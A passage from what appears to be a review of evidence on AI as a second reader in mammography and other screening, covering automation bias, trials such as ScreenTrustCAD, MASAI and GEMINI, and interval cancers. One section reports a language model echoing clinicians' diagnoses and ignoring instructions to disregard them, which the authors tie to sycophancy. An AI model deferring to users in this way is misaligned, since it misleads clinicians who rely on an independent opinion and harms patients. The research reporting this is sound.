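Automation bias means accepting a machine's output despite evidence that should have led one to reject it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment on mammograms, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

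Qazi and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and checking its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 14 percentage points lower than the others on diagnostic reasoning after adjustment, and their first-choice diagnosis was right 18 points less often. About 70 per cent of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The loss on the altered cases was presumably larger than the average suggests, because the other three recommendations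 were sound.

Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice. Part of the gap therefore reflects the benefit of right advice, and without an unaided group we cannot tell how much reflects harm from wrong advice. *Do as AI say* has the same limitation. It also found that wrong advice was about as persuasive when physicians thought a radiologist had written it, which is a reason to be careful with the word "automation".

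*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares the accuracy of 46 physicians with and without a language model. They answered 70.8 per cent of questions correctly alone and 82.6 per cent with the model. Physicians switched to the correct answer 64 per cent of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, but gave up a correct answer 35 per cent of the time when they were right and the model was wrong.

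Citations made the physicians more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. With a supporting citation, they adopted 77 per cent of correct advice, up from 34 per cent without one, and resisted only 35 per cent of wrong advice, down from 92 per cent.

The consequences for a pair of readers show up in the audit example used earlier, with 80 errors in 1,000 cases by the clinician alone, 60 by the model alone and 15 by both. Suppose that the clinician now sees the model's answer and responds as these physicians did, and that the cases both got wrong stay wrong:

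| Clinician's final answers | Own errors corrected | Model's errors adopted | Total errors | Errors shared with the model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Without seeing the model's answer | 0 | 0 | 95 | 15 |
| After advice without citations | 27 | 5 | 73 | 20 |
| After advice with citations | 62 | 39 | 72 | 54 |

Clinicians make almost the same number of errors with either kind of advice, so a hospital that measured only their accuracy would see almost no difference. With citations, however, the clinician's answer matches the model's in three-quarters of these errors, so no disagreement would alert an arbitrator to them.

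Experiments use far more wrong advice than a working system would give, so it is useful to study ordinary practice too. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at a large American health system that introduced AI software for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the software's positive findings in the first year and 12 per cent by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have started checking it less carefully, and agreement rates alone cannot distinguish the two.

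Follow-up scans give only limited evidence of whether the radiologists or the software was right. Only 3.8 per cent of patients had one within 30 days. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the software did not detect, neither found a clot in 54 per cent of these follow-up scans. The radiologists may have been wrong the first time, but treatment may also have dissolved some of the clots.

Reduced effort is even harder to detect. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours, but this includes time in the queue, so it barely measures how carefully anyone looked. The software also recorded how often radiologists moved the mouse over its alerts. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91 per cent of its positive findings, while those who did so rarely and those who did so most often each agreed with 81 per cent. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues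 suggest that some radiologists disagree after checking an alert and others because they largely bypass it. None of this shows whether a first reader searches less thoroughly when an AI system will read the same images afterwards, the form of reduced effort that matters most for reader replacement.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a clinician who neither trusts nor distrusts AI too much can combine its opinion with their own badly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays alone, with an AI system's estimated probabilities of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI system was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, while the clinical history did. The researchers measured accuracy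 by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI system's, but not by the right amount. Agarwal and colleagues found that the model that best described their behaviour combined two errors. The radiologists gave the AI system's prediction too little weight relative to their own information, and they treated the two as independent even though both came partly from the same X-ray.

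A clinician can give an AI prediction too little weight and still be swayed by it too much, as an invented example shows. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. A shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, a probability of 31 per cent. An AI system then reports the condition too, and taken alone its report would also multiply the odds by four. If the report were independent evidence, the odds would rise to 16 to 9, or 64 per cent. If the system had merely responded to the same shadow, its report would add nothing and the probability would stay at 31 per cent. A cautious radiologist who lets the report only double the odds arrives at 8 to 9, or 47 per cent, which is too low if the report is independent and too high if it merely reflects the same shadow.

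Agarwal and colleagues prove that a person who only underweights AI predictions still benefits from seeing them, though less than they could. But a person who treats dependent evidence as independent can make worse decisions than they would have made without the AI system. This fits their experimental results, in which the predictions helped when the AI system was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were already confident.

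Under blinded double reading, the arbitrator has to combine the opinions instead of either reader. An arbitrator who sees that a radiologist and an AI system have marked the same spot may count this as two separate reasons for suspicion. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the two raise the same false alarms, which they seem to do less often than two radiologists. An arbitrator would need to know that rate for the particular system in use, and few are likely to.

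### When the model answers second

The model can also defer to the clinician. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, assigned 70 American clinicians to work on written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. In one group, the model analysed each case before the clinician answered. In the other, the clinicians answered first and gave their answers to the model along with the case. In both groups, the model then wrote a comparison of the two opinions, and clinicians could revise their answers.

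Clinicians scored 75 per cent with conventional resources, 82 per cent when the model gave a second opinion and 85 per cent when it gave the first. The difference between 82 and 85 per cent could be due to chance. The model alone averaged 87 per cent.

In this trial, mentioned earlier, the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of sampled cases when it answered second and 3 per cent when it answered first. It sometimes followed the clinician even when it was instructed to disregard the clinician's answer. Everett and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which training on human ratings can encourage.

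A system that receives only mammograms cannot copy the radiologist's opinion. A hospital could also prevent a language model from copying the clinician's opinion by giving it only the case, in a separate session. The order in which the two read the case would then affect only the human.

In the trial, clinicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who judged first, even though judging first should protect their independence. Among clinicians who judged first, scores on these decisions rose in 52 instances after they saw the model's opinion and fell in 12. If the model is usually right, clinicians who rely on it more will usually do better. Independent judgement helps when the model is wrong, and a trial with an accurate model and six cases contains few such errors.

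A broader review, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), combined studies of clinicians working with language models. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using a model did not consistently outperform it. Three studies measured time and together found no overall saving. The quality of clinical documents improved, but factual errors remained common, at roughly 26 to 36 per cent. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. Many such studies also used models well behind current ones. A better model gives wrong advice less often, but it does not make clinicians better at recognising wrong advice.

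### Hiding opinions, recording them and dividing the work

Blinded reading is the most direct protection, because readers cannot defer to an opinion they have not seen. The English screening records described earlier suggest that blinding has a modest effect when both readers are human, mostly when the first reader wants a recall. No comparable figures exist for radiologists paired with an AI system in routine screening.

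Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza (2021), in *Studying human-AI collaboration protocols*, calculated what independent opinions could achieve under different rules. They used ten radiologists' separate readings of 427 knee scans and formed teams of two radiologists with an AI system as the second reader. The radiologists averaged 80.8 per cent accuracy and the AI system 81.7 per cent. Cabitza and colleagues compared the teams with a stronger AI system that the teams did not use:

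| Rule | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stronger AI system alone | 84.5% | 94.8% | 76.3% |
| Third reader settles disagreements by majority | 87.7% | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| More confident of the first two readers decides | 82.4% | 76.0% | 87.5% |
| Abnormal if either of the first two flags it | 81.3% | 95.2% | 70.0% |

The majority rule was more accurate than the stronger AI system, though it missed more of the injured knees. Letting the more confident reader decide was barely better than using a single reader. The third reader judged each scan without knowing that the others had disagreed, whereas arbitrators in screening usually know. The AI system always read second and no reader influenced another, so the calculation compares ways of combining opinions and cannot show how much influence blinding prevents.

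Hiding an opinion is different from hiding its source. The Strasbourg second readers corrected more errors when they knew the source, and the experiments with labels give little reason to conceal it. An arbitrator who has to see the flags should probably know which ones came from the AI system and what kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

A weaker protection, recommended by Amoei and colleagues, is to have clinicians record a judgement before they see the AI system's answer. An experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, suggests this may not achieve much if clinicians can still change their minds. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30 per cent of the AI system's recommendations by one category. When radiologists saw the wrong recommendation first, they followed it in 36.1 per cent of these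 cases. When they saw it after an initial reading, they changed a correct judgement to the wrong one in 33.9 per cent. The difference is small, and the first figure may include mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway, so judging first offered little visible protection.

Recording a judgement can still help if it counts towards the decision, as the first reader's vote does in double reading. If a service let the reader change that vote after seeing the AI system's score, fewer disagreements would go to arbitration, and some of those dropped would be cases where the reader had been right.

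Other remedies are meant to help people judge the advice. When Pesapane and colleagues added coloured maps showing which areas had influenced the AI system, the two rates fell to 17.8 and 17.2 per cent. But the radiologists had already read the same mammograms in two earlier sessions, so familiarity may explain part of the fall. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians who received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which were wrong. Physicians who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher. Three other language models supplied the ratings, so in effect these physicians had an automated check on the first model.

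Extra opinions can also make people too sceptical of AI advice. In online experiments reported in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), participants who received a second opinion alongside an AI system's recommendation followed the recommendation less often when it was wrong, but also rejected it more often when it was right. This happened whether the second opinion came from other people or another AI system.

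Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have argued for separating the roles of radiologists and AI, so that clinicians are no longer asked to combine their opinions with a machine's. Agarwal and colleagues' experimental data provide some support for this. They calculated who should diagnose each patient, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time, and found that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Few should go to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction, though many more would if radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own judgment.

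This is a calculation from an experiment on chest X-rays, and no service has tested the arrangement on the patients concerned. The arrangement also removes the second reading, since each case goes to a single reader. Blinded reader replacement separates the roles but keeps the second reading, and only the arbitrators have to weigh one opinion against the other.

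## What happened when AI took the second reader's place

Screening services in Sweden, Germany, Denmark and Scotland have used AI on the mammograms of women attending screening, and England has begun a large trial. Their results are hard to combine because the AI systems did different jobs. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled three prospective studies and found 13 per cent more cancers with AI, with a confidence interval from 17 per cent fewer to 55 per cent more. The reviewers advise against using the figure because the three studies "asked different questions". One of them, AI-STREAM in South Korea, took place in a programme where one person reads each mammogram, so there was no second reader to replace.

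The main studies differ in at least four ways:

| Study | Humans reading each mammogram | AI score decides how many | When humans see the AI's output | Who settles disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, Stockholm | Two, with AI as a third reader | No | At the consensus discussion | Two radiologists |
| Third-reader study, Germany | Two, with AI as a third reader | No | At the consensus conference | Both readers and a programme director |
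| MASAI, Sweden | One or two | Yes | While reading | Consensus meeting, if a reader asks for one |
| PRAIM, Germany | Two | No | When they clear a woman the AI finds suspicious | Consensus conference |
| GEMINI, Aberdeen | Two, or one in simulations | In simulations | At an extra review after the routine decision | Two or three arbitrators |
| EDITH, replacement arm, England | One | No | After the first reading | A third expert or a panel |
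| EDITH, triage arm, England | One or two | Yes | While reading | A third expert or a panel |

A fair comparison of a human and a machine as second reader would change only who does the second reading. Only the replacement arm of EDITH does this in live screening, and it has no results yet. ScreenTrustCAD and the German third-reader study come close. In both, two radiologists and an AI system judged every woman's images, so the researchers could work out what each pair would have found.

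The idea of replacing the second reader predates today's AI. In the English trial CADET II, which Fiona Gilbert and colleagues published in 2008, one reader using software that marked suspicious areas found 198 of 227 cancers, and two readers found 199. The single reader recalled 3.9 per cent of women, and the two readers recalled 3.4 per cent. The single reader saw the software's marks, so the trial tested an assisted human rather than an independent machine.

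### What each reader adds

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the main results of ScreenTrustCAD. Between April 2021 and June 2022, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without access to the others' opinions. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists held a consensus discussion, in which they could see the AI system's score and marks.

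| Readers | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| First radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Of the 269 cancers, the AI system flagged 19 that both radiologists missed, and the second radiologist flagged 8 that both the first radiologist and the AI system missed. Replacing the second radiologist with the AI system therefore increases the number of cancers flagged by 11, or 4 per cent, with a confidence interval from no gain to 9 per cent. The study's official aim was only to show that replacement would not reduce detection by more than 15 per cent, roughly the gap between the most and least sensitive quarters of radiologists.

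Lehnen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Germany. Two radiologists found 105 cancers, one radiologist and the AI system 110 or 111 (an average over the readers), and all three together 115. Subtraction gives the contribution of each additional reader in both studies:

| Reader added | Extra cancers | Extra discussions | Extra recalls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Second radiologist, to a radiologist and AI, Stockholm | 8 | 1,030 | 160 |
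| AI, to two radiologists, Stockholm | 19 | 1,898 | 87 |
| Second radiologist, to a radiologist and AI, Germany | 4–5 | 416 | 134 |
| AI, to two radiologists, Germany | 10 | 861 | 149 |

In both Stockholm and Germany, the AI system found about twice as many additional cancers as the second radiologist, but it also led to about twice as many discussions. In Stockholm, it took 100 discussions of cases flagged only by AI to find one cancer, compared with about 130 discussions of cases flagged only by the second radiologist. In Germany, both figures were around 90. Much of the AI system's advantage may therefore come from flagging more women, as with the looser threshold in the Norwegian data.

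The later breakdown of the Stockholm recalls, described earlier, suggests the same and covers slightly fewer women and 235 cancers. An average radiologist flagged 4.3 per cent of the women and 77 per cent of the cancers, while the AI system flagged 5.5 per cent of the women and 92 per cent of the cancers. But there is also some sign that the AI system erred on different cases from the radiologists. A radiologist missed 23 per cent of the cancers overall and 35 per cent of those the other radiologist had missed, while the AI system missed about 8 per cent of both groups. These figures leave out cancers that nobody found at screening, which could change the comparison if there were many.

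The calculation for the radiologist and the AI system also assumes that the consensus discussion would have reached the same decisions without the second radiologist's opinion, but the people in that discussion knew all three opinions. In the later breakdown, the AI system and exactly one radiologist flagged 61 cancers. That radiologist was presumably the second one in about half of these cases, so without the second radiologist, about 30 cancers would have reached the discussion with only the AI system's flag. The radiologists there recalled far fewer women when only the AI system had flagged them. Some of these cancers would probably have been missed, and missing 11 of them would have cancelled the gain.

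Dembrower and colleagues point to an error in the opposite direction. Two radiologists had cleared the women whom only the AI system flagged, and this counted against recalling them in the discussion. If the AI system had replaced one reader, only one radiologist would have cleared them, so the discussion might have led to more recalls. The AI system had marked the right place in all 19 women with cancer whom it alone had flagged.

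ScreenTrustCAD also could not show whether a radiologist reads less carefully when the only other reader is a machine, because every first reader in the trial knew that another radiologist would read the same images.

In the row for AI alone, where only the AI system chose cases for discussion, detection would have been almost the same as with two radiologists, and recalls would have fallen by 47 per cent. The first radiologist's reading added 15 cancers to those found through the AI system's flags, but it also added 695 recalls. With AI alone, humans would still decide whom to recall, but no human would read most women's images. Dembrower and colleagues say that a service would first need to make sure someone considers earlier mammograms and symptoms.

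The number of cancers found also doesn't show what kind they are. In the German study, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI system flagged were of a type that usually grows slowly and responds to hormone treatment. Of the 13 cancers that the AI system missed, four were triple-negative, a type that lacks the three usual targets for drug treatment and tends to grow fast. The remaining radiologist would still catch many of the cancers that the AI system missed. Among all cancers outside the slow-growing group, the AI system flagged 35 of 40 and an average reader 36 of 40, so there was no sign that AI had an advantage in the cancers where early detection matters most. There may still be an advantage that the study had too few cases to detect.

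### From the trial to routine use in Stockholm

Capio Sankt Göran, the hospital that ran ScreenTrustCAD, later replaced one of its two radiologists with the AI system in routine screening. According to Nicholls, in *One AI, one radiologist*, the change took effect in June 2023. It fills one gap left by the trial, because first readers now know that the other reader is an AI system.

Dembrower presented early results at a conference in December 2024. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024) compares 16,217 examinations read by two radiologists with 26,629 read by one radiologist and the AI system. With the AI system, the share of women flagged rose from 7.4 to 8.7 per cent, while the share recalled fell from 2.8 to 2.5 per cent. Reading time fell by 36 per cent, and a queue of five to six weeks disappeared.

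The effect on detection is less clear. The published rates rose by about 15 per cent, from 4.8 to 5.5 cancers per 1,000 women, but the published counts, 93 cancers before and 154 after, work out at 5.7 and 5.8 per 1,000, which is hardly any change. Nicholls later gives a 12 per cent rise in detection and a 26 per cent fall in recalls, but no counts to check these figures. A comparison of two periods also reflects any other change at the hospital, including changes in which women came for screening.

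Interval cancers would be more informative. Dembrower expected results by June 2025, but none seem to have appeared. The trial cannot compare interval cancers between a human pair and a human-AI pair, because two radiologists and the AI system read every woman's images. An interval cancer in ScreenTrustCAD is one that all three readers missed or that the consensus discussion dismissed. Follow-up can show how many the discussion dismissed and which readers had flagged them. To learn how many interval cancers occur when an AI system replaces a radiologist, researchers need data on women whose images were read only by one radiologist and the AI system, such as those screened at the hospital since 2023.

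### MASAI and the cancers that appear later

MASAI is the only large randomised trial with interval-cancer results. It assigned 105,915 Swedish women either to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the outcome after two years:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
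|---|---:|---:|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of the interval is just within MASAI's preset limit, which allowed the rate with AI to be at most 20 per cent higher. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI support did not make interval cancers much more common, but it does not establish that AI support prevented any.

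The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because most of the extra 76 or so cancers that screening found with AI would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The interval cancer counts and published sensitivities imply totals of about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Two randomly assigned groups of this size should have had similar numbers of cancers, though chance could explain part of the gap.

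If both groups had 355 cancers that would have come to light within two years, sensitivity with AI would be about 77 per cent, an improvement of 3 percentage points instead of nearly 7. The next screening round should help settle this, because a group whose cancers were found early should have fewer left to find. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, said in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team plans to study it. It is encouraging that the AI group already had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), although the trial was not designed to test those differences.

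These results don't isolate the effect of replacing the second reader, because the AI system in MASAI never made its own recall decision. It scored each examination from 1 to 10, and a second radiologist read only those scoring 10. The radiologists saw the score and, for scores of 8 or higher, marks on suspicious areas. For the highest-scoring 1 per cent, the protocol called for recall unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The improvement could have come from the marks, the extra attention given to high-scoring examinations, or the firm advice to recall the top 1 per cent. Removing the second radiologist from the other examinations might even have caused a few cancers to be missed, but these other changes would then have more than made up for them.

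Lång's team is now running the AI system on the control group's mammograms. The team will then be able to compare radiologists with and without AI support on examinations with similar scores, and so separate some of these effects.

Even so, MASAI is relevant to whether every mammogram needs two human readers. The number of screen readings fell by 44 per cent, which implies that nearly nine in ten women had only one radiologist read their images. Overall results were at least as good as with two radiologists. However, the radiologists who read alone knew the AI system's score, so the trial does not show that a single independent reading would have been enough.

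### Why simulations can favour either pair

Several larger studies put an AI system in the second reader's place using old records. Sossavi and colleagues list the results, including those of the Danish study *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which tested two thresholds on 257,671 examinations:

| Simulation | Cancers per 1,000, human and AI | Cancers per 1,000, two humans | Recalled, human and AI | Recalled, two humans |
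|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Southern Denmark, looser threshold | 5.53 | 5.74 | 3.36% | 2.70% |
| Southern Denmark, stricter threshold | 5.13 | 5.74 | 2.71% | 2.70% |
| Western Australia | 6.37 | 6.97 | 3.14% | 3.38% |
| United Kingdom and Hungary | 9.72 | 10.12 | 2.80% | 2.80% |

In each simulation, the human-AI pair found 4 to 11 per cent fewer cancers, whereas in Stockholm it found more. The Danish rows show the usual trade-off between finding cancers and avoiding recalls. But the way the simulations resolved disagreements also made a drop in detection almost certain. When the AI system disagreed with the first reader, they used the original arbitrator's decision, or the original second reader's if there had been no arbitration. If both human readers had cleared a woman and the AI system flagged her, there was no arbitration on record, so the simulation used the second reader's decision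 and cleared her again.

With that rule, the AI system could lose cancers that only the second reader had flagged, but it could rarely gain one that both readers had missed. In Stockholm, the rule would have removed all 19 of the AI system's extra cancers while still counting the 8 it lost. Such simulations therefore give close to a worst case for detection. When Sossavi and colleagues pooled the studies of independent AI readers, the human-AI pairs found 2 per cent fewer cancers, with a confidence interval from 8 per cent fewer to 5 per cent more. That estimate combines these simulations with ScreenTrustCAD, so it probably understates what a live service would find.

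A Dutch study published in August 2025 had a more favourable result. According to AuntMinnie's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening*, Ritse Mann and colleagues in Nijmegen found that one human reader with AI detected more cancers than two human readers, whatever the density of the breast tissue. Diagnostic Imaging (2025), which appears to describe the same study, adds that many of the women later diagnosed with cancer might have benefited from earlier detection by AI. Of the later cancers that AI had flagged and radiologists had missed, 16.6 per cent were larger than 20 mm.

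Such a calculation credits the AI system with cancers that nobody found at the time. In the London study, arbitrators upheld only a quarter of the flags on interval and next-round cancers, so the benefit in practice could be far smaller than the simulated benefit.

### Keeping the second human for some cases or all of them

PRAIM, the largest of the completed studies, kept both human readers. It followed screening at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real world implementation of AI*). When a radiologist cleared an examination that the AI system had flagged as suspicious, a "safety net" highlighted the area for another look (Healthcare in Europe, *Mammography screening enhanced by AI*). The cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 among 260,739 women in the AI group, 17.6 per cent higher than among 201,079 women with ordinary double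 reading (MedPath, *AI-supported mammography screening demonstrates 17.6% increase in breast cancer detection*).

The radiologists in PRAIM chose when to use the AI system, and the study's size cannot make up for this lack of random assignment. If they used it more often for women with suspicious images, or if the more skilled radiologists used it more, detection would have been higher in the AI group even without the system's help. Adding an AI system to two radiologists raised detection by 8 per cent in Stockholm and 9.5 per cent in the smaller German study. Some of the larger increase in PRAIM may therefore come from differences between the groups, though showing the AI system's finding to the reader straight away could also be more effective than sending it to a panel.

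The Capital Region of Denmark has reduced human reading in routine breast cancer screening. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) cites the region's results: one more cancer detected per 1,000 women, 20.5 per cent fewer recalls and 33.5 per cent less reading. If every woman had gone from two human readers to one, reading would have fallen by about half, so roughly a third of women presumably still had two. The result supports using a second human reader selectively, but it does not show how a machine would perform in that role.

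de Vries and colleagues carried out their own study, GEMINI, in Aberdeen, and compared 17 ways of using one AI system on the same women. Two human readers judged the mammograms of all 10,889 women in the main analysis, without seeing the AI system's output. If the routine process cleared a woman whom the AI system had flagged, arbitrators looked at her images again. This happened 1,345 times. The arbitrators recalled 55 of the women, and 11 had cancer. In seven of those 11 cases routine reading had not sent the woman to arbitration at all. In the other four, arbitrators had already seen the images once and decided against recall.

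The team simulated the savings from using the AI system as second reader, and combined some of these simulations with the live extra review. Four of the 17 workflows show the main trade-offs, each compared with ordinary double reading:

| Workflow | Cancers | Recalls | Human reads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two humans, then review of AI flags | +11 | +11.3% | +6% |
| AI is second reader only if it and the first reader both clear the woman | 0 | −12.2% | −37% |
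| AI is second reader whenever it agrees with the first reader | −1 | −5.8% | −44% |
| AI is second reader if both clear the woman, plus review of AI flags | +11 | −0.8% | −31% |

The second row is a limited form of reader replacement. A second human still reads the images if either the first reader or the AI system flags them, but not if both clear the woman. In Aberdeen, this would have missed none of the 106 cancers found by ordinary double reading, and it would have avoided the second human's false alarms in women whom the first reader and the AI system had both cleared. The fourth row, which de Vries and colleagues chose in advance as their main workflow, gives up some of the saving to review the AI system's own flags. Its 31 per cent saving assumes one arbitrator for each review, and with three it would be 19 per cent.

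Finding no loss among only 106 cancers is compatible with a true loss of up to about 3 per cent. In other studies, the second human alone found 3 of 352 screen-detected cancers in London (0.9 per cent), 8 of 250 in Stockholm (3.2 per cent) and 4 or 5 of 105 in Germany. So when a first reader and an AI system both clear a woman, a second human seldom finds a cancer at that screen. All these figures depend on the AI system's threshold, and none includes cancers that the second human would also have missed.

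Arbitrators took no more than 30 seconds over 63 per cent of the extra reviews in Aberdeen, and three of the 11 cancers came from these short reviews. They most often dismissed an AI flag because they saw no notable change from earlier mammograms. The AI system could not read roughly one in ten of the examinations it received, because they fell outside its approved use. Those women would still need two human readers, so the savings across a whole service would be smaller than the table suggests. The ranking of the 17 workflows is uncertain, since some differed by only one cancer, and three-year results on interval cancers are still to come.

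### What EDITH can settle

EDITH will be the first large trial to randomly assign women to a human or an AI second reader. Its entry in the ISRCTN trial registry sets a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Each centre will run all three arms described earlier, and the trial will randomly assign it one approved AI system. In the triage arm, the AI system reads first, and human readers know its result. One human reads low-scoring examinations, two read high-scoring ones, and those with very high scores always go to arbitration.

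Choosing the AI system at random is valuable because most earlier studies tested only one, so it is unclear whether their results would hold for another. Readers will also know whether their partner is a person or an AI, so the comparison will include any change in how carefully they search. In that respect it will be more realistic than ScreenTrustCAD.

EDITH will treat an AI arm as acceptable on recalls if it adds no more than two per 1,000 women. The test for cancer detection is harder, because the arm must detect at least one more cancer per 1,000. The investigators took this figure from MASAI, where radiologists saw the AI system's marks while reading. In ScreenTrustCAD, replacing the second radiologist with AI added only 0.2 cancers per 1,000. If EDITH's replacement arm produces the same increase, it will fall far short of the target.

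Replacement could still be worthwhile if the trial misses its target for improved detection, because a service short of radiologists might be content to find the same number of cancers with much less reading. The registration doesn't specify how large a drop in detection would still count as no worse, so people could easily mistake a failure to prove improvement for evidence of harm. The confidence interval for the difference in detection will be more useful than whether the trial met its target.

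In November 2025 the registry listed the trial as not yet recruiting and due to enrol women from May 2026 to November 2028. The trial is now under way. Its most important comparison will not be available until the 2030s because interval cancers require long follow-up.

### Eye photographs and chest X-rays

Double reading is also common in screening for eye disease, where it is easier to study because specialists can recheck a photograph at any time. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, used 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye from a Seoul hospital. Three retina specialists and an AI system had read each photograph independently. The researchers combined these readings afterwards, using another specialist's reading to settle any disagreement between the first two.

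| Disease | Sensitivity, human pair | Sensitivity, human and AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Diabetic retinopathy (damage from diabetes) | 97.4% | 95.9–96.8% |
| Retinal vein occlusion (a blocked vein) | 98.2% | 98.5–99.4% |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 84.5% | 84.2–95.0% |

Replacing a specialist nearly halved the number of human readings. For the first two diseases, the differences in sensitivity were small enough to be due to chance. The specialists often disagreed about macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, and the result for it depended on which two of them worked with the AI system. Two of the three combinations were clearly more sensitive than the human readers alone, but somewhat less specific. One reason may be that the specialists differed widely in how often they flagged this disease, from 7.8 to 17.4 per cent of images. By the final standard, 14.2 per cent of images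 showed it.

The three specialists also helped set that standard. If all three missed a diseased eye, the study counted it as healthy, so the AI system could get no credit for finding it. This makes the human pair look better than it was and hides the joint misses that matter most to the difference explanation. The study also left out photographs too borderline for a senior ophthalmologist to classify. Two of its four authors work for the company that makes the AI system.

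Arbitration corrected many more of the AI system's false alarms than its misses. For macular degeneration, it removed 64 to 94 per cent of the false alarms but recovered only 2 to 20 of the 67 diseased images the AI system had missed. Under the study's rule, a miss was recovered only if both specialists flagged the image, so in at least 47 of the 67 cases one or both of them had also missed the disease.

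The evidence from chest X-rays concerns the first reader. Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, studied a Japanese lung cancer programme in which screening physicians read first and a specialist second. They used the specialist's findings as the standard for 1,847 examinations that the programme had referred as suspected lung cancer. The first readers detected 59.3 per cent of the lesions, while three versions of an AI system detected between 62.5 and 77.3 per cent.

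This suggests that software could replace the less specialised of the two readers. It isn't evidence that software could replace the specialist, who by definition missed none of the lesions. The lesions were suspected cancers, not confirmed ones, so a higher detection rate doesn't necessarily mean that more cancers were found.

The AI systems raised 65 to 147 false alarms per 1,000 normal examinations, compared with 2 for the first readers. This comparison makes the first readers look better than they were, because the normal examinations came only from people whom the programme had already judged healthy, which excludes any false alarm that led to a referral. The burden on the specialist would still be large, since even the system with the fewest false alarms would have produced about 21,000 across the programme's 320,329 examinations.

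## Faults that affect many cases at once

An AI system can match human second readers on average and still expose a screening programme to a risk that they do not. A large programme has many second readers with different weaknesses. If one of them tends to overlook faint calcifications, only the women whose images that person reads are affected. An AI system with the same weakness reads every case, so it could miss faint calcifications thousands of times. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one fault makes many readings, or several safeguards, fail together. Eckhardt and Lee's theory explains a different problem, in which two readers miss the same case.

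### One reader in place of forty

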